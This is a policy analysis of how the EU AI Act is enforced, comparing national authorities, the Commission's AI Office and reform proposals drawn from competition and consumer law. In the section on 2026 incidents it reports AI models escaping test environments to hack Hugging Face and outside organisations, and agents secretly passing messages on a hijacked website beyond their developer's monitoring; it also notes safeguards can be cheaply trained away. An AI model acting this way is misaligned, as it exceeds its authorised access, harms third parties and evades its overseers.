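Spain created a specialised agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial. Under the draft law that CMS describes, it would enforce the transparency rules, most of the act's bans, and the high-risk rules in five areas, including biometrics, education and employment. A single agency can gather scarce specialists in one place. But the Spanish agency is attached to the ministry responsible for digital policy, which also promotes the Spanish AI industry.

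A September 2025 law gave the leading role in Italy to the national cybersecurity agency. The central bank and two other financial regulators supervise AI in their own sectors, and the government's digital agency oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. The cybersecurity agency has technical staff that most regulators lack. However, the prime minister appoints and can remove its head. If the agency enforced competition law, this arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the directive's rules.

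Cyprus has given the work to two existing regulators, according to Parisini and Dervishaj. Its communications commissioner is the market surveillance authority and contact point and oversees certification bodies, while the data protection commissioner supervises AI in its own field. This arrangement is cheap, and companies can easily understand it, but the communications commissioner, a small telecoms regulator, now needs expertise in subjects from exam marking to recruitment.

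Cullen International lists nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, that have given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. EU telecoms law protects the heads of those regulators from arbitrary dismissal, so the regulators have some independence, though the protections were written for telecoms work. Ireland plans an AI office under its Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to Foxxe Labs' *Ireland's AI Office and the August 2026 Enforcement Crunch*. The same department oversees the state agency that attracts foreign technology companies to Ireland, the kind of link that made critics suspicious of the country's data protection enforcement.

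The choice of authority can weaken enforcement even if no minister interferes in a case. In *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello mapped how all 27 member states implemented four digital laws, including the AI Act. They conclude that governments sometimes choose authorities with little connection to the subject and adjust enforcement effort to domestic political priorities.

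### An enforcer inside the Commission

The AI Office, which sits in the Commission's directorate for digital policy, supervises frontier models regardless of the national arrangements. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no legal independence. The directive's ban on instructions protects only national officials, not the AI Office's staff, who answer to the Commission's leadership.

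The Commission also finances European AI projects and negotiates trade agreements for the whole Union. The AI Office has both an enforcement and a promotional role. It reported on its enforcement activities and its innovation work at a November 2026 meeting of the act's advisory forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials who help companies grow can learn a lot about the technology, but they may hesitate to restrict a product that the Commission presents as a European success.

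When the EU's AI Office gained its powers over models in August 2026, its unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The office as a whole had more than 125 staff by the Commission's count in 2025, but many of them write guidance, support research or work on policy.

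Whether 36 people are enough depends on how much work an evaluation takes. If evaluating one model took six people three months, the unit could evaluate 24 models a year, provided it did nothing else. If incident reports and information requests took half its time, it could evaluate 12. A few leading developers, each releasing several models a year, could use up that capacity.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase the team from 36 to 160 people by 2030. It predicts that a team of 36 will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Nair reported for the news site Forkast that the office has since sought about 40 more contract staff, including technologists and lawyers. Contract staff can start sooner than permanent officials, but they are more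 likely to leave, possibly for the companies they have been investigating.

Lawmakers cautiously addressed the AI Office's resource problem in the 2026 amendment. The office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so Parliament and the member states can still approve less money than it needs. The preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but gives no number or date.

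The amendment also lets the office recover the full cost of supervising an AI system from a company that has broken the rules. This could pay for expensive tests, but it also gives the office a small financial reason to find an infringement, since it recovers nothing from a company it clears. The directive's preamble warns against a similar incentive in competition law.

### Criticism of the pace

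Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, including from an ally of its president, Ursula von der Leyen. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Four months is a short time compared with the Commission's competition cases, which usually take years, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. If a decision comes after the developer has replaced the model, it can still punish the company but is too late to protect anyone from that model.

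The evidence so far fits a shortage of staff better than capture, because the office acted soon after it could and its unit is small. But it is too early to be confident. The office prefers informal dialogue to formal decisions, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an official was holding back out of patience or because of a warning.

### Pressure from governments

The US government openly opposes European technology rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory toward American companies. In December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. He had also been the commissioner responsible for the AI Act when the Commission proposed it.

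Trade policy can influence the Commission's enforcement decisions, as a competition case shows. In early September 2025, the Commission delayed a planned fine on Google over its advertising technology, reportedly because the trade commissioner objected during tense talks with Washington. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The objection apparently affected only the timing, but a national authority with no role in trade policy would not have faced such an objection from within.

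American pressure has continued in AI policy. Uuk reports that in autumn 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, acknowledged that the US government opposed international AI rules because it feared they would hold back innovation. She said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules and seeking an international agreement. There is no documented case of the Commission dropping an AI Act investigation because of American pressure, though it could only have done so in the past few months.

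European governments with their own AI developers have also tried to weaken the rules. In November 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding duties on general-purpose models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's most prominent model developers. The final act contains binding duties despite their opposition. The three governments tried to change the law openly, which is a normal part of politics. Asking the Commission to spare a national company from an investigation would be different, and the public would be much less likely to hear of it.

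### Harder to capture, or a bigger prize

A single EU enforcer is probably harder for a company to influence through jobs and investment than national ones. Suppose a developer offers to build a €4 billion data centre in Lithuania. The investment would equal about 5% of Lithuania's annual economic output, but about 0.02% of the EU's. A Lithuanian minister would have a strong reason to keep the developer happy, while an official in Brussels would have to consider 26 other countries that gain nothing from the project.

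The Commission has also resisted large member states. *Independence of Competition Authorities* gives the example of the Commission's 2019 decision to block Siemens' takeover of Alstom's rail business, which the French and German governments had publicly supported. This is good evidence of independence, but it comes from merger control, where the Commission has to approve or block a notified merger by a deadline. The AI Office, by contrast, can usually choose whether to open an investigation, so it could give in to a government without announcing a decision.

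A developer gains more, however, by influencing the AI Office than by influencing a national authority. If one national authority is persuaded to ignore a hiring tool, the developer gains only that country's market, and another country can still start the process that removes the tool everywhere in the EU. But no national authority can enforce the model duties in place of the AI Office, so a developer that persuades the office to ignore a dangerous model gains the whole EU market. In the WhatsApp case, by contrast, the Italian competition authority could act before the Commission had opened its investigation.

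Centralising enforcement helps least against pressure from a foreign government that can threaten the entire EU economy. The US government would gain little by pressuring Lithuania's market surveillance authority. It could gain more by pressuring the Commission, which both supervises American models and negotiates with the US over tariffs. Supporters of an independent AI agency want to separate those tasks.

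Pooling staff has clear advantages. Thirty-six specialists in one unit can share computers, test methods and experience, while one or two in each member state could not evaluate a frontier model properly. But a shortage in that unit slows supervision of every frontier model in the EU at once. National authorities might be the first outsiders to notice, when the office refuses their requests for action or answers them late. The rules on such requests do not oblige the office to publish its answers.

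## Cases that fall between enforcers

The AI Act gives the AI Office and the national authorities separate subjects, so an authority that wants to act may find that part of the problem is another enforcer's responsibility, or no one's. Competition authorities rarely face this problem, because any of them can examine all of a company's conduct under Articles 101 and 102. When a competition case goes unexamined, it is usually because no authority chose to pursue it.

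Some of these gaps exist only because enforcement is divided, and a single enforcer would close them. It could do no more than national enforcers about gaps that exist because the act has no rule for the case.

### When the product and the model have different makers

Suppose a Lisbon company sells schools an essay-marking tool built on an American frontier model. In 2028 Portuguese officials find that the tool gives lower marks to pupils whose first language is not Portuguese. The company blames the model, which the officials have no power to investigate.

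They would start with the company's files, including the documentation that the developer must give to firms that build on its model. That documentation describes what the model can do and where it is weak, but it probably won't explain a bias in marking Portuguese essays.

The company can also ask the developer for more. Article 25(4) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this rule punishable by a fine. It is unclear whether a national authority could fine a frontier developer for such a breach. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components but not suppliers of general-purpose models, which suggests that lawmakers meant it to cover model developers.

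If that fails, the officials can ask the AI Office for the information under Article 75(3), once they have made "all appropriate efforts" to get it themselves. The office has 30 days to answer and decides which information is relevant, so the officials who know the product don't choose which facts about the model they see. Competition authorities can share information more freely. Under Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003, they can give one another any fact, including confidential information, and use it as evidence.

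The AI Office may not have the information either. Before its powers took effect in August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Office can now demand access, but a thorough evaluation would probably take longer than 30 days.

Unlike Article 75(3), Article 88(2) also covers products that are not high-risk, but it sets no deadline. The Portuguese authority could use it to ask the Commission to test how the model treats essays by non-native speakers.

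### When the fault lies in the combination

The model might mark fairly when given neutral instructions, and the company's software, which tells the model to reward "natural phrasing", might be harmless with other models. But together they penalise pupils who write correct but unusual Portuguese.

For high-risk products, the law makes the company responsible for how the whole tool performs, so the authority can order it to fix or withdraw the tool without proving which part caused the bias. But the company cannot retrain the model, and may only be able to hide the problem by giving the model better instructions. Other firms may have built the same fault into their own products. The AI Office might not hear of the fault, and even if it did, the model's developer might not have broken any rule. The strictest model duties concern systemic risks, and biased essay marking in some schools probably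 isn't one.

Products that are not high-risk are a harder problem. For example, a diet app from an unrelated firm might sometimes recommend dangerous fasting to teenagers. If the app tells users they are talking to an AI and avoids the prohibited practices, it may comply fully with the AI Act. Article 75(3) would not apply, and a national authority would have little to enforce even if it knew everything about the model. A single AI enforcer would face the same problem, because the act has no rule on the quality of the app's advice. Consumer protection or product safety law might still help.

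General-purpose products fall in between. An office assistant, for example, can be used directly for a high-risk purpose such as ranking job applicants. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a product breaks the rules, they must evaluate it together with the AI Office under Article 75(2). Joint evaluation avoids the information problem, but the article does not specify who leads it or what happens if they disagree.

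Complaints are divided in the same way. The Lisbon company could report that the developer had broken its duties through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open only to firms that build on a model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the public complaints tool covers matters under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. A pupil with an unfair mark would therefore have to complain to the Portuguese authority about the marking tool.

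### Firms that modify a model

A firm that changes a model substantially can become the provider of a new one, with its own duties to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a change as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the act.

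If a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a frontier model, a modifier would have to use more than 10^26 to become a provider. That is ten times the amount at which the law presumes a new model poses systemic risk. Because developers often keep their training figures secret, the guidelines set a fallback of a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, for modifiers that cannot find out or estimate the original figure. Two firms making the same change to the same model could therefore have different duties, depending on what they know about it.

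The threshold measures training compute, which is a poor guide to danger. Someone could use perhaps 10^20 operations, a millionth of the 10^26 in the example, to train an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) to stop refusing dangerous requests. That person would not be a model provider, so the AI Office could not enforce the model duties against them. It could ask whether the original developer had foreseen and reduced this risk before publishing the weights. If the modifier only republished the altered weights and never sold a product, a national authority might have no AI system to investigate.

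The same threshold can also determine who supervises a product. If a firm modifies a model enough to become its provider and then builds a hiring tool on it, the model and the tool have the same provider, so the AI Office is the only enforcer for the tool's provider under Article 75(1). If the modification is smaller, national authorities supervise the tool. Officials in Madrid may therefore have to estimate how much computing power a firm used before they know whether they are responsible for the case.

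### Agents that combine several models

An AI agent may use one company's model to plan, another's to write code and a third's to read images. Article 75(1) covers a system "where the model and the system are developed by the same provider", which is written as if each system had only one model. If OpenAI sold an agent that did most of its work with an OpenAI model but used a Google model for images, the AI Office would probably supervise it. It is less clear who would supervise the agent if the two models shared the work equally, or if the agent chose a different model for each task.

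*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents complicate the division between the AI Office and national authorities and may delay intervention. It notes that most agents count as AI systems under the act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. An authority investigating an ordinary shopping agent therefore cannot use Article 75(3) to learn about the models behind it.

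Agents also deal with one another. Suppose a developer's purchasing agent and an unrelated firm's sales agent agree on a fraudulent order. The AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the other firm, so each would see only one side of the exchange unless they shared records. Most of the act's duties concern the design of a single system, and both agents might have passed their tests separately.

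### Who hears about a serious incident

The act has separate reporting rules for systems and models. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, gives early warning as the first purpose of reporting, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns. Early warning works only if the reports reach someone who can see the pattern.

| What went wrong | Who receives the report | Who hears next |
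|---|---|---|
| High-risk system under national supervision | Authority where the incident occurred | The Commission, immediately |
| High-risk system under the AI Office | AI Office | Authority where the provider or its representative is located |
| Released model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No fixed rule |
| Another firm's product that is not high-risk | Nobody, unless it also counts as a serious incident involving the model | No rule |
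| Model that has not been released | Disputed | No rule |

For high-risk systems, the provider normally has up to 15 days to report the incident after learning of it. The European Commission's *Article 73* shortens this deadline to ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Because every national authority must also notify the Commission, its officials could notice that five incidents in five countries involved the same model, if the reports named it.

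Information flows less well from the AI Office to national authorities. Suppose a developer's own high-risk tool harms people in Seville and the developer's representative is in Dublin. The developer reports to the AI Office, which must inform the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) does not require the office to tell the Spanish authority, which is best placed to find the victims and check whether local employers still use the tool. The office could choose to do so. The gap exists only because enforcement is divided, and adding one sentence to the law would close it.

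The reporting duty for high-risk systems formally began to apply in August 2026. It probably has no practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that define those systems do not take effect until then.

Article 55 requires model providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems does not cover reports under Article 55.

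The definition of a serious incident does not fit models well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it requires a malfunction or incident of an AI system that leads to a listed kind of harm. A model that behaves alarmingly but harms nobody may fall outside it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison of EU and Californian law that found that neither has a duty to report near misses or a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If a flaw caused minor medication errors for 5,000 patients, it is possible that none of them would have to be reported.

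### Military and security uses

The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them, so neither the AI Office nor a national market surveillance authority can inspect them under it. Oversight depends on each country's ministers, parliaments and courts.

The exclusion for military and national security uses covers AI systems rather than models, so the AI Office still supervises a frontier model on the civilian market when an intelligence agency builds on it. The office could examine how the developer tested the model for cyberattack risks, but not how the agency uses it. If a developer built a model only for an army and never placed it on the market, the office could probably examine neither its testing nor its use.

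The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a defence ministry lent its system to police for ordinary burglary cases, the act would apply to that use. The responsible authority might never find out, because the system would still be secret. Governments also have an incentive to label a use as national security. In other fields, the Court of Justice has ruled that invoking national security is not enough to escape EU law, but nobody can challenge a use they don't know about. Centralising enforcement would change little here, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

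### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. A separate exclusion covers systems and models made solely for scientific research. The preamble, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), also excludes models used only for "research, development and prototyping activities" before release.

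These exclusions have limits. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that publishing a model alongside a paper, on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may bring the model within the act. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", so a company cannot claim it for a public trial by calling the trial research.

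Some of the act's duties begin before release. For example, a developer may have to tell the Commission about a model with systemic risk while still building it, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", release or use. These provisions are hard to reconcile with excluding development completely. One possible reading is that a developer must deal with risks from the development period once it releases the model, but not if it never releases it.

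### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left their test environment without human direction and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, too recorded unsanctioned action by agents, with 19 cases in ten evaluation runs.

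Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead lawmaker on AI, complained that "we learned of" the Hugging Face incident "from a corporate blog". A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public (quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). Both statements could be true if "we" meant Parliament. The official's account weakens the charge that Brussels knew nothing, but a private message is not a legally required report, and the companies could apparently decide what to tell the Commission and when.

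The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide on 24 August, according to MLex (2026). Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

In another OpenAI incident that came to light around the same time, the company's agents had taken over a disused German website and spent two months passing messages to one another there. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web noted that nobody had explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil, given that the agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable harm.

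By mid-October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a Euronews report. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

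### The dispute over the research exclusion

There is disagreement about whether the act covers these incidents at all, but nobody disputes that the AI Office, rather than a national authority, is the right enforcer for them.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, which Article 2(8) excludes, and the duty to report applies to models on the market. He concludes that there is no clear channel for reporting such a case to the AI Office. His argument follows the wording of the rules closely, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

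However, the case also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that this model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Those duties probably give the Commission its easiest grounds for taking up the case, but they may not cover the more capable model, which regulators would most want to examine.

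The Commission has suggested a broader argument, telling MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. The act's preamble offers some support for this. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service is normally treated as having placed the model on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The argument may still not cover a test on servers in California, because the act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as doing so in the Union.

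Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exclusion cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and operates in the real world. That fits the rule's purpose of protecting research that stays in the laboratory. But the act treats real-world testing as something a company plans, with a system used for its intended purpose. An escape is neither planned nor intended, so a court might hesitate to call it testing in real-world conditions.

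Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach does not give enough legal certainty. He said lawmakers would have to update the act if the exclusion is as broad as some lawyers think. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, said that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. He is wrong about the law, since Article 93 allows the Commission to demand a restriction, withdrawal or recall, though these powers do little about a model that was never on sale.

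On the wording alone, the exclusion probably covers a test of an unreleased model that stays inside the laboratory. The case for applying the act is much stronger when the test involves a released model. It is strongest for the duty to assess and reduce risks, which expressly mentions development, and weakest for the duty to report. If the Commission opens formal investigations and the companies challenge its decisions, the EU courts may have to settle the question.

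### What a single enforcer would not fix

A simple way to sort these gaps is to imagine that the AI Office took over every national authority's powers and the rest of the act stayed the same.

| Case | With a single enforcer |
|---|---|
| Portuguese officials cannot see how the model behind a marking tool works | Solved, because the same body could examine both |
| The Spanish authority is not told about harm in Seville | Solved, if the body shared reports with its own local staff |
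| An agent uses several developers' models | The dispute over competence disappears, but the blame is still hard to assign |
| A diet app gives dangerous advice but breaks no rule in the act | Unchanged |
| Someone cheaply removes a model's safeguards | Mostly unchanged |
| An unreleased model breaks into outside systems | Unchanged |
| An army uses an AI system in secret | Unchanged |

The gaps that come from dividing enforcement are mostly gaps in information, and they affect ordinary products more than frontier models. The most serious incidents of 2026 exposed a problem of scope in an area where the AI Office already had exclusive power.

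EU competition law also leaves some conduct uncovered, but national governments can fill some of these gaps with stricter laws, as several have done for abuse of economic dependence. The AI Act gives them less room to do so. A country might still be able to regulate what the act excludes, including tests before release, but that would help little because most frontier developers run their tests in the United States.

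## Proposals for a different division of powers

The AI Act's division of powers is recent, and lawmakers could change it again. Other fields of EU law offer four models: a single enforcer in the Commission, national authorities that investigate and decide together, an independent agency, and the mixed teams that supervise Europe's largest banks. Governments' comments during the 2026 negotiations show which changes they would resist.

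### What governments wanted to keep

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 governments on a compromise text of February 2026. That text would make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms, except for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. Spain did not object to this clause. Germany supported central supervision of the largest platforms and of most products from developers of models with systemic risk, but was sceptical of going further.

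The Dutch government pointed out that if the AI Office declined a case, national authorities could not act even if they suspected a breach. It also expected the office's exclusive jurisdiction to grow as small organisations found it easier to build general-purpose models. Estonia wanted to limit the office to cross-border cases. Germany objected that responsibility would depend on who had developed the model rather than on the system's risk, and that financial supervisors would lose AI cases in their own sector.

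Austria was concerned about supervision of the police, border authorities and courts. A supervisor learns a lot about the inner workings of the organisations it checks, so Austria wanted one that nobody else in the chain of command could use to interfere with them. It said the AI Office could not "by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions".

The final amendment added exceptions for the administration of justice and for systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The comments suggest that these were added because financial supervisors already know their sector and because governments did not want a Commission department looking into their courts and police. The exception for police and border authorities is narrower than Austria and the Netherlands had asked for, because it does not cover systems that these bodies buy from an AI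 developer.

Lawmakers gave national authorities the right to an answer from the AI Office within four months, but did not close the gap that the Dutch had identified. Portugal asked how national authorities would be involved after an incident on their territory. The final rules still do not require the office to notify the authority in the country where the harm occurred.

Lawmakers did not adopt Ireland's proposal that the AI Office should supervise platform systems only where the authority in the platform's home country had not acted. Ireland first wanted to see whether the similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. Because many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, the proposal would have given Irish authorities the first chance to act in cases involving those platforms and recreated much of the GDPR's one-stop shop.

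### Giving Brussels more cases

The Digital Markets Act goes furthest towards central enforcement. National authorities can investigate a suspected breach if their own law allows it, but only the Commission can find that a gatekeeper has broken the Act. Member states also may not add their own obligations for the same purpose as the Act.

In March 2024, the month the main duties took effect, the Commission opened cases against Apple, Google and Meta. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or consent to having their personal data combined. These decisions applied throughout the EU and took about 13 months, compared with an average of four and a half years in competition cases.

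Having a single enforcer explains only part of that speed. The Digital Markets Act lists what gatekeepers must and must not do, so the Commission does not have to define a market or prove dominance. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is much less specific, and centralising more cases would not make it clearer.

The Commission now wants similar powers in consumer law, where it can coordinate national authorities but cannot enforce the rules itself, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports. Consumer groups have long complained about the results. Euroconsumers' *A Quantum Leap for European Consumer Enforcement* (2026) describes "fragmented, delayed, and contradictory national responses" to the same infringement, citing disputes over Ryanair and cabin luggage. The retailers' association EuroCommerce also wants the Commission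 to have a stronger mandate over certain EU-wide infringements, according to EUbusiness' *EuroCommerce calls for stronger enforcement of consumer protection law*.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to investigate large consumer protection cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities would keep the other cases, with timelines for the main steps in cross-border ones (EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026)). Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

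*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains why the proposal to give the Commission new powers also changes the rules. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, but the main law on unfair commercial practices is a directive, which each country has written into its own law. The Commission therefore proposed to replace the directive with a regulation. The Commission would then take on "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under current consumer law, these are infringements that do harm in at least two thirds of the member states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the EU's population.

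The maximum fines would differ greatly. Suppose a company earns €50 billion worldwide, including €10 billion from the countries concerned. National law must allow a maximum fine of at least €400 million, which is 4% of the €10 billion. The Commission could impose up to €3 billion.

The AI Act is already a regulation, so lawmakers could add a similar threshold without rewriting its duties. The AI Office would take over a case if an AI system harmed people in at least 18 countries, regardless of who made the underlying model. National authorities would still handle a hiring tool sold only in Ireland, Germany and Spain. This would partly answer Germany's objection, because responsibility would depend on how far the harm had spread rather than on corporate ownership.

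However, harm often becomes visible in one country first, and under a threshold officials would lose time arguing over whether it had reached 18 countries. If national authorities lost their powers as soon as a case qualified, none could act as early as Italy did against ChatGPT.

The main objection to further centralisation is that the AI Office can hardly cope with its present work. Every case it declined or delayed would leave the whole EU without enforcement, which was the Dutch concern on a larger scale. More staff would help, and lawmakers could also let a national authority act on its own territory if the office declined a case or missed a deadline. That would bring back some divergence, but only where there would otherwise be no enforcement.

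### Investigating and deciding together

Martijn Snoep, chairman of the Dutch competition authority, proposes keeping the national authorities and having them act jointly. His plan is for cross-border cases too small for the Commission to prioritise, such as a supplier that stops shops in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg from buying where its prices are lowest.

Snoep proposes joint investigative teams. Each authority would collect evidence under its national powers, share it with the others and keep an identical copy of the file, so that companies could inspect it and judges could review it in every country. The team could then write a joint statement of objections, which sets out what a company has allegedly done wrong.

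After that, the authorities would still take separate decisions, so Snoep offers three ways to align them:

- The Commission decides on the basis of the team's work. This produces one outcome, but the Commission is short of resources, and national authorities may not want to build a case for somebody else to decide.
- Each authority adopts a nearly identical decision. They keep their autonomy and can adjust fines to local conditions, but courts in different countries can still disagree.
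- The authorities adopt one joint decision under a common procedure. This removes the most divergence and requires the most drastic legal change.

He concedes that sceptics may call him naive, and that they may be right. The teams are the more realistic part of the plan, because one already exists. In November 2025 the Dutch authority and the Commission formed the first such team under the Digital Markets Act to examine cloud services (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Dutch authority also wants common rules on inspections and confidentiality. Without common confidentiality rules, company secrets shared among five authorities would be only as safe as they are at the authority with the weakest protection.

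National AI authorities can already propose joint investigations of high-risk systems. To conduct them regularly, they would need to tell one another when they open a case, as competition authorities tell the Commission. They would also need a clear right to use each other's confidential files as evidence, and an AI Office official on the team when a product runs on a frontier model.

Most of all, the authorities would need a single shared test. In the earlier example, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified older applicants and the limit is 6%. If three authorities each run 400 test applications, there is about a 38% chance that they will disagree on whether the tool passes. If they pool the 1,200 applications, they get one result, and the chance of wrongly failing the tool is about 5%, compared with 15% for a single authority testing alone.

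Sharing the cost would also help. If the €500,000 test would prevent €100,000 of harm in each country, six authorities could pay about €83,000 each, which would make the test worthwhile for all of them.

For AI products, near-identical national decisions would be the easiest of Snoep's options, because each authority already restricts products in its own market. With a single joint decision, it would be unclear which court should hear an appeal. National courts review national authorities and the EU courts review EU bodies, but a decision made jointly by five national authorities would fit neither system. Data protection law avoids this problem by giving the binding vote to a board that is an EU body. Lawmakers could give the AI Board a similar vote, but the result would be credible only if the board's members were independent of their governments.

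Joint teams depend on volunteers, which is their most serious weakness. An authority with one overworked specialist is unlikely to join, and one that wants to protect a local firm won't. Sweden feared that even the AI Office's requests for help could disrupt national authorities' own work, and it asked for a right to refuse them in defined circumstances. A duty to join would require funding. Still, a team can proceed without the reluctant authority, and if it restricts a product, under the AI Act's safeguard procedure the other countries must either object or restrict it too.

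### The review of Regulation 1/2003

The Dutch plan requires a change to Regulation 1/2003, which the Commission is reviewing. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) gave a timetable with a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, consultation of the European Parliament late that year, and agreement among the member states in 2027 and 2028. The proposal does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2004 rules still apply and national authorities keep their present powers.

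The options known so far would not return competition enforcement to Brussels. In its call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) described the experience of parallel enforcement as "overwhelmingly positive". The law firm Paul Weiss (2025) found that most of the ideas did not fundamentally depart from the existing regulation. The largest change for national authorities would be a limit on how far national laws, such as Germany's, can go beyond Article 102 in restricting conduct by a single firm.

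Bonini reported in *Competition* (2026) that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of planning to centralise decisions and called this "a step in the wrong direction". Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, replied that the Commission did not envisage eliminating national enforcement powers.

The Commission is therefore seeking more power in consumer law, where it has no enforcement role. It is largely keeping the shared system in competition law, where it can already take any case it wants. This suggests that a central enforcer may not need exclusive powers if it can step in when national enforcement fails, which the AI Office cannot do for most AI systems.

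### An agency outside the Commission

Other proposals aim to make the AI Office more independent of the Commission. In June 2023, while negotiating the original act, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, although its role would have been mainly to advise and coordinate. Novelli and colleagues compare the present office with a decentralised agency, like those for food safety and medicines, that would have had more freedom from the Commission's political agenda. In 2026, Austria made a more modest request that the AI Office be required to meet the same standards of independence and resources as national authorities.

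An agency would separate enforcement from the Commission's industrial and trade policy, and its director would have a fixed term.

EU law limits how much such an agency could decide. The body that ran the European Coal and Steel Community let two organisations manage a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bills for the levy, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 1958. Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, because delegating wide discretion to make policy would shift responsibility to a body to which the treaties did not give it.

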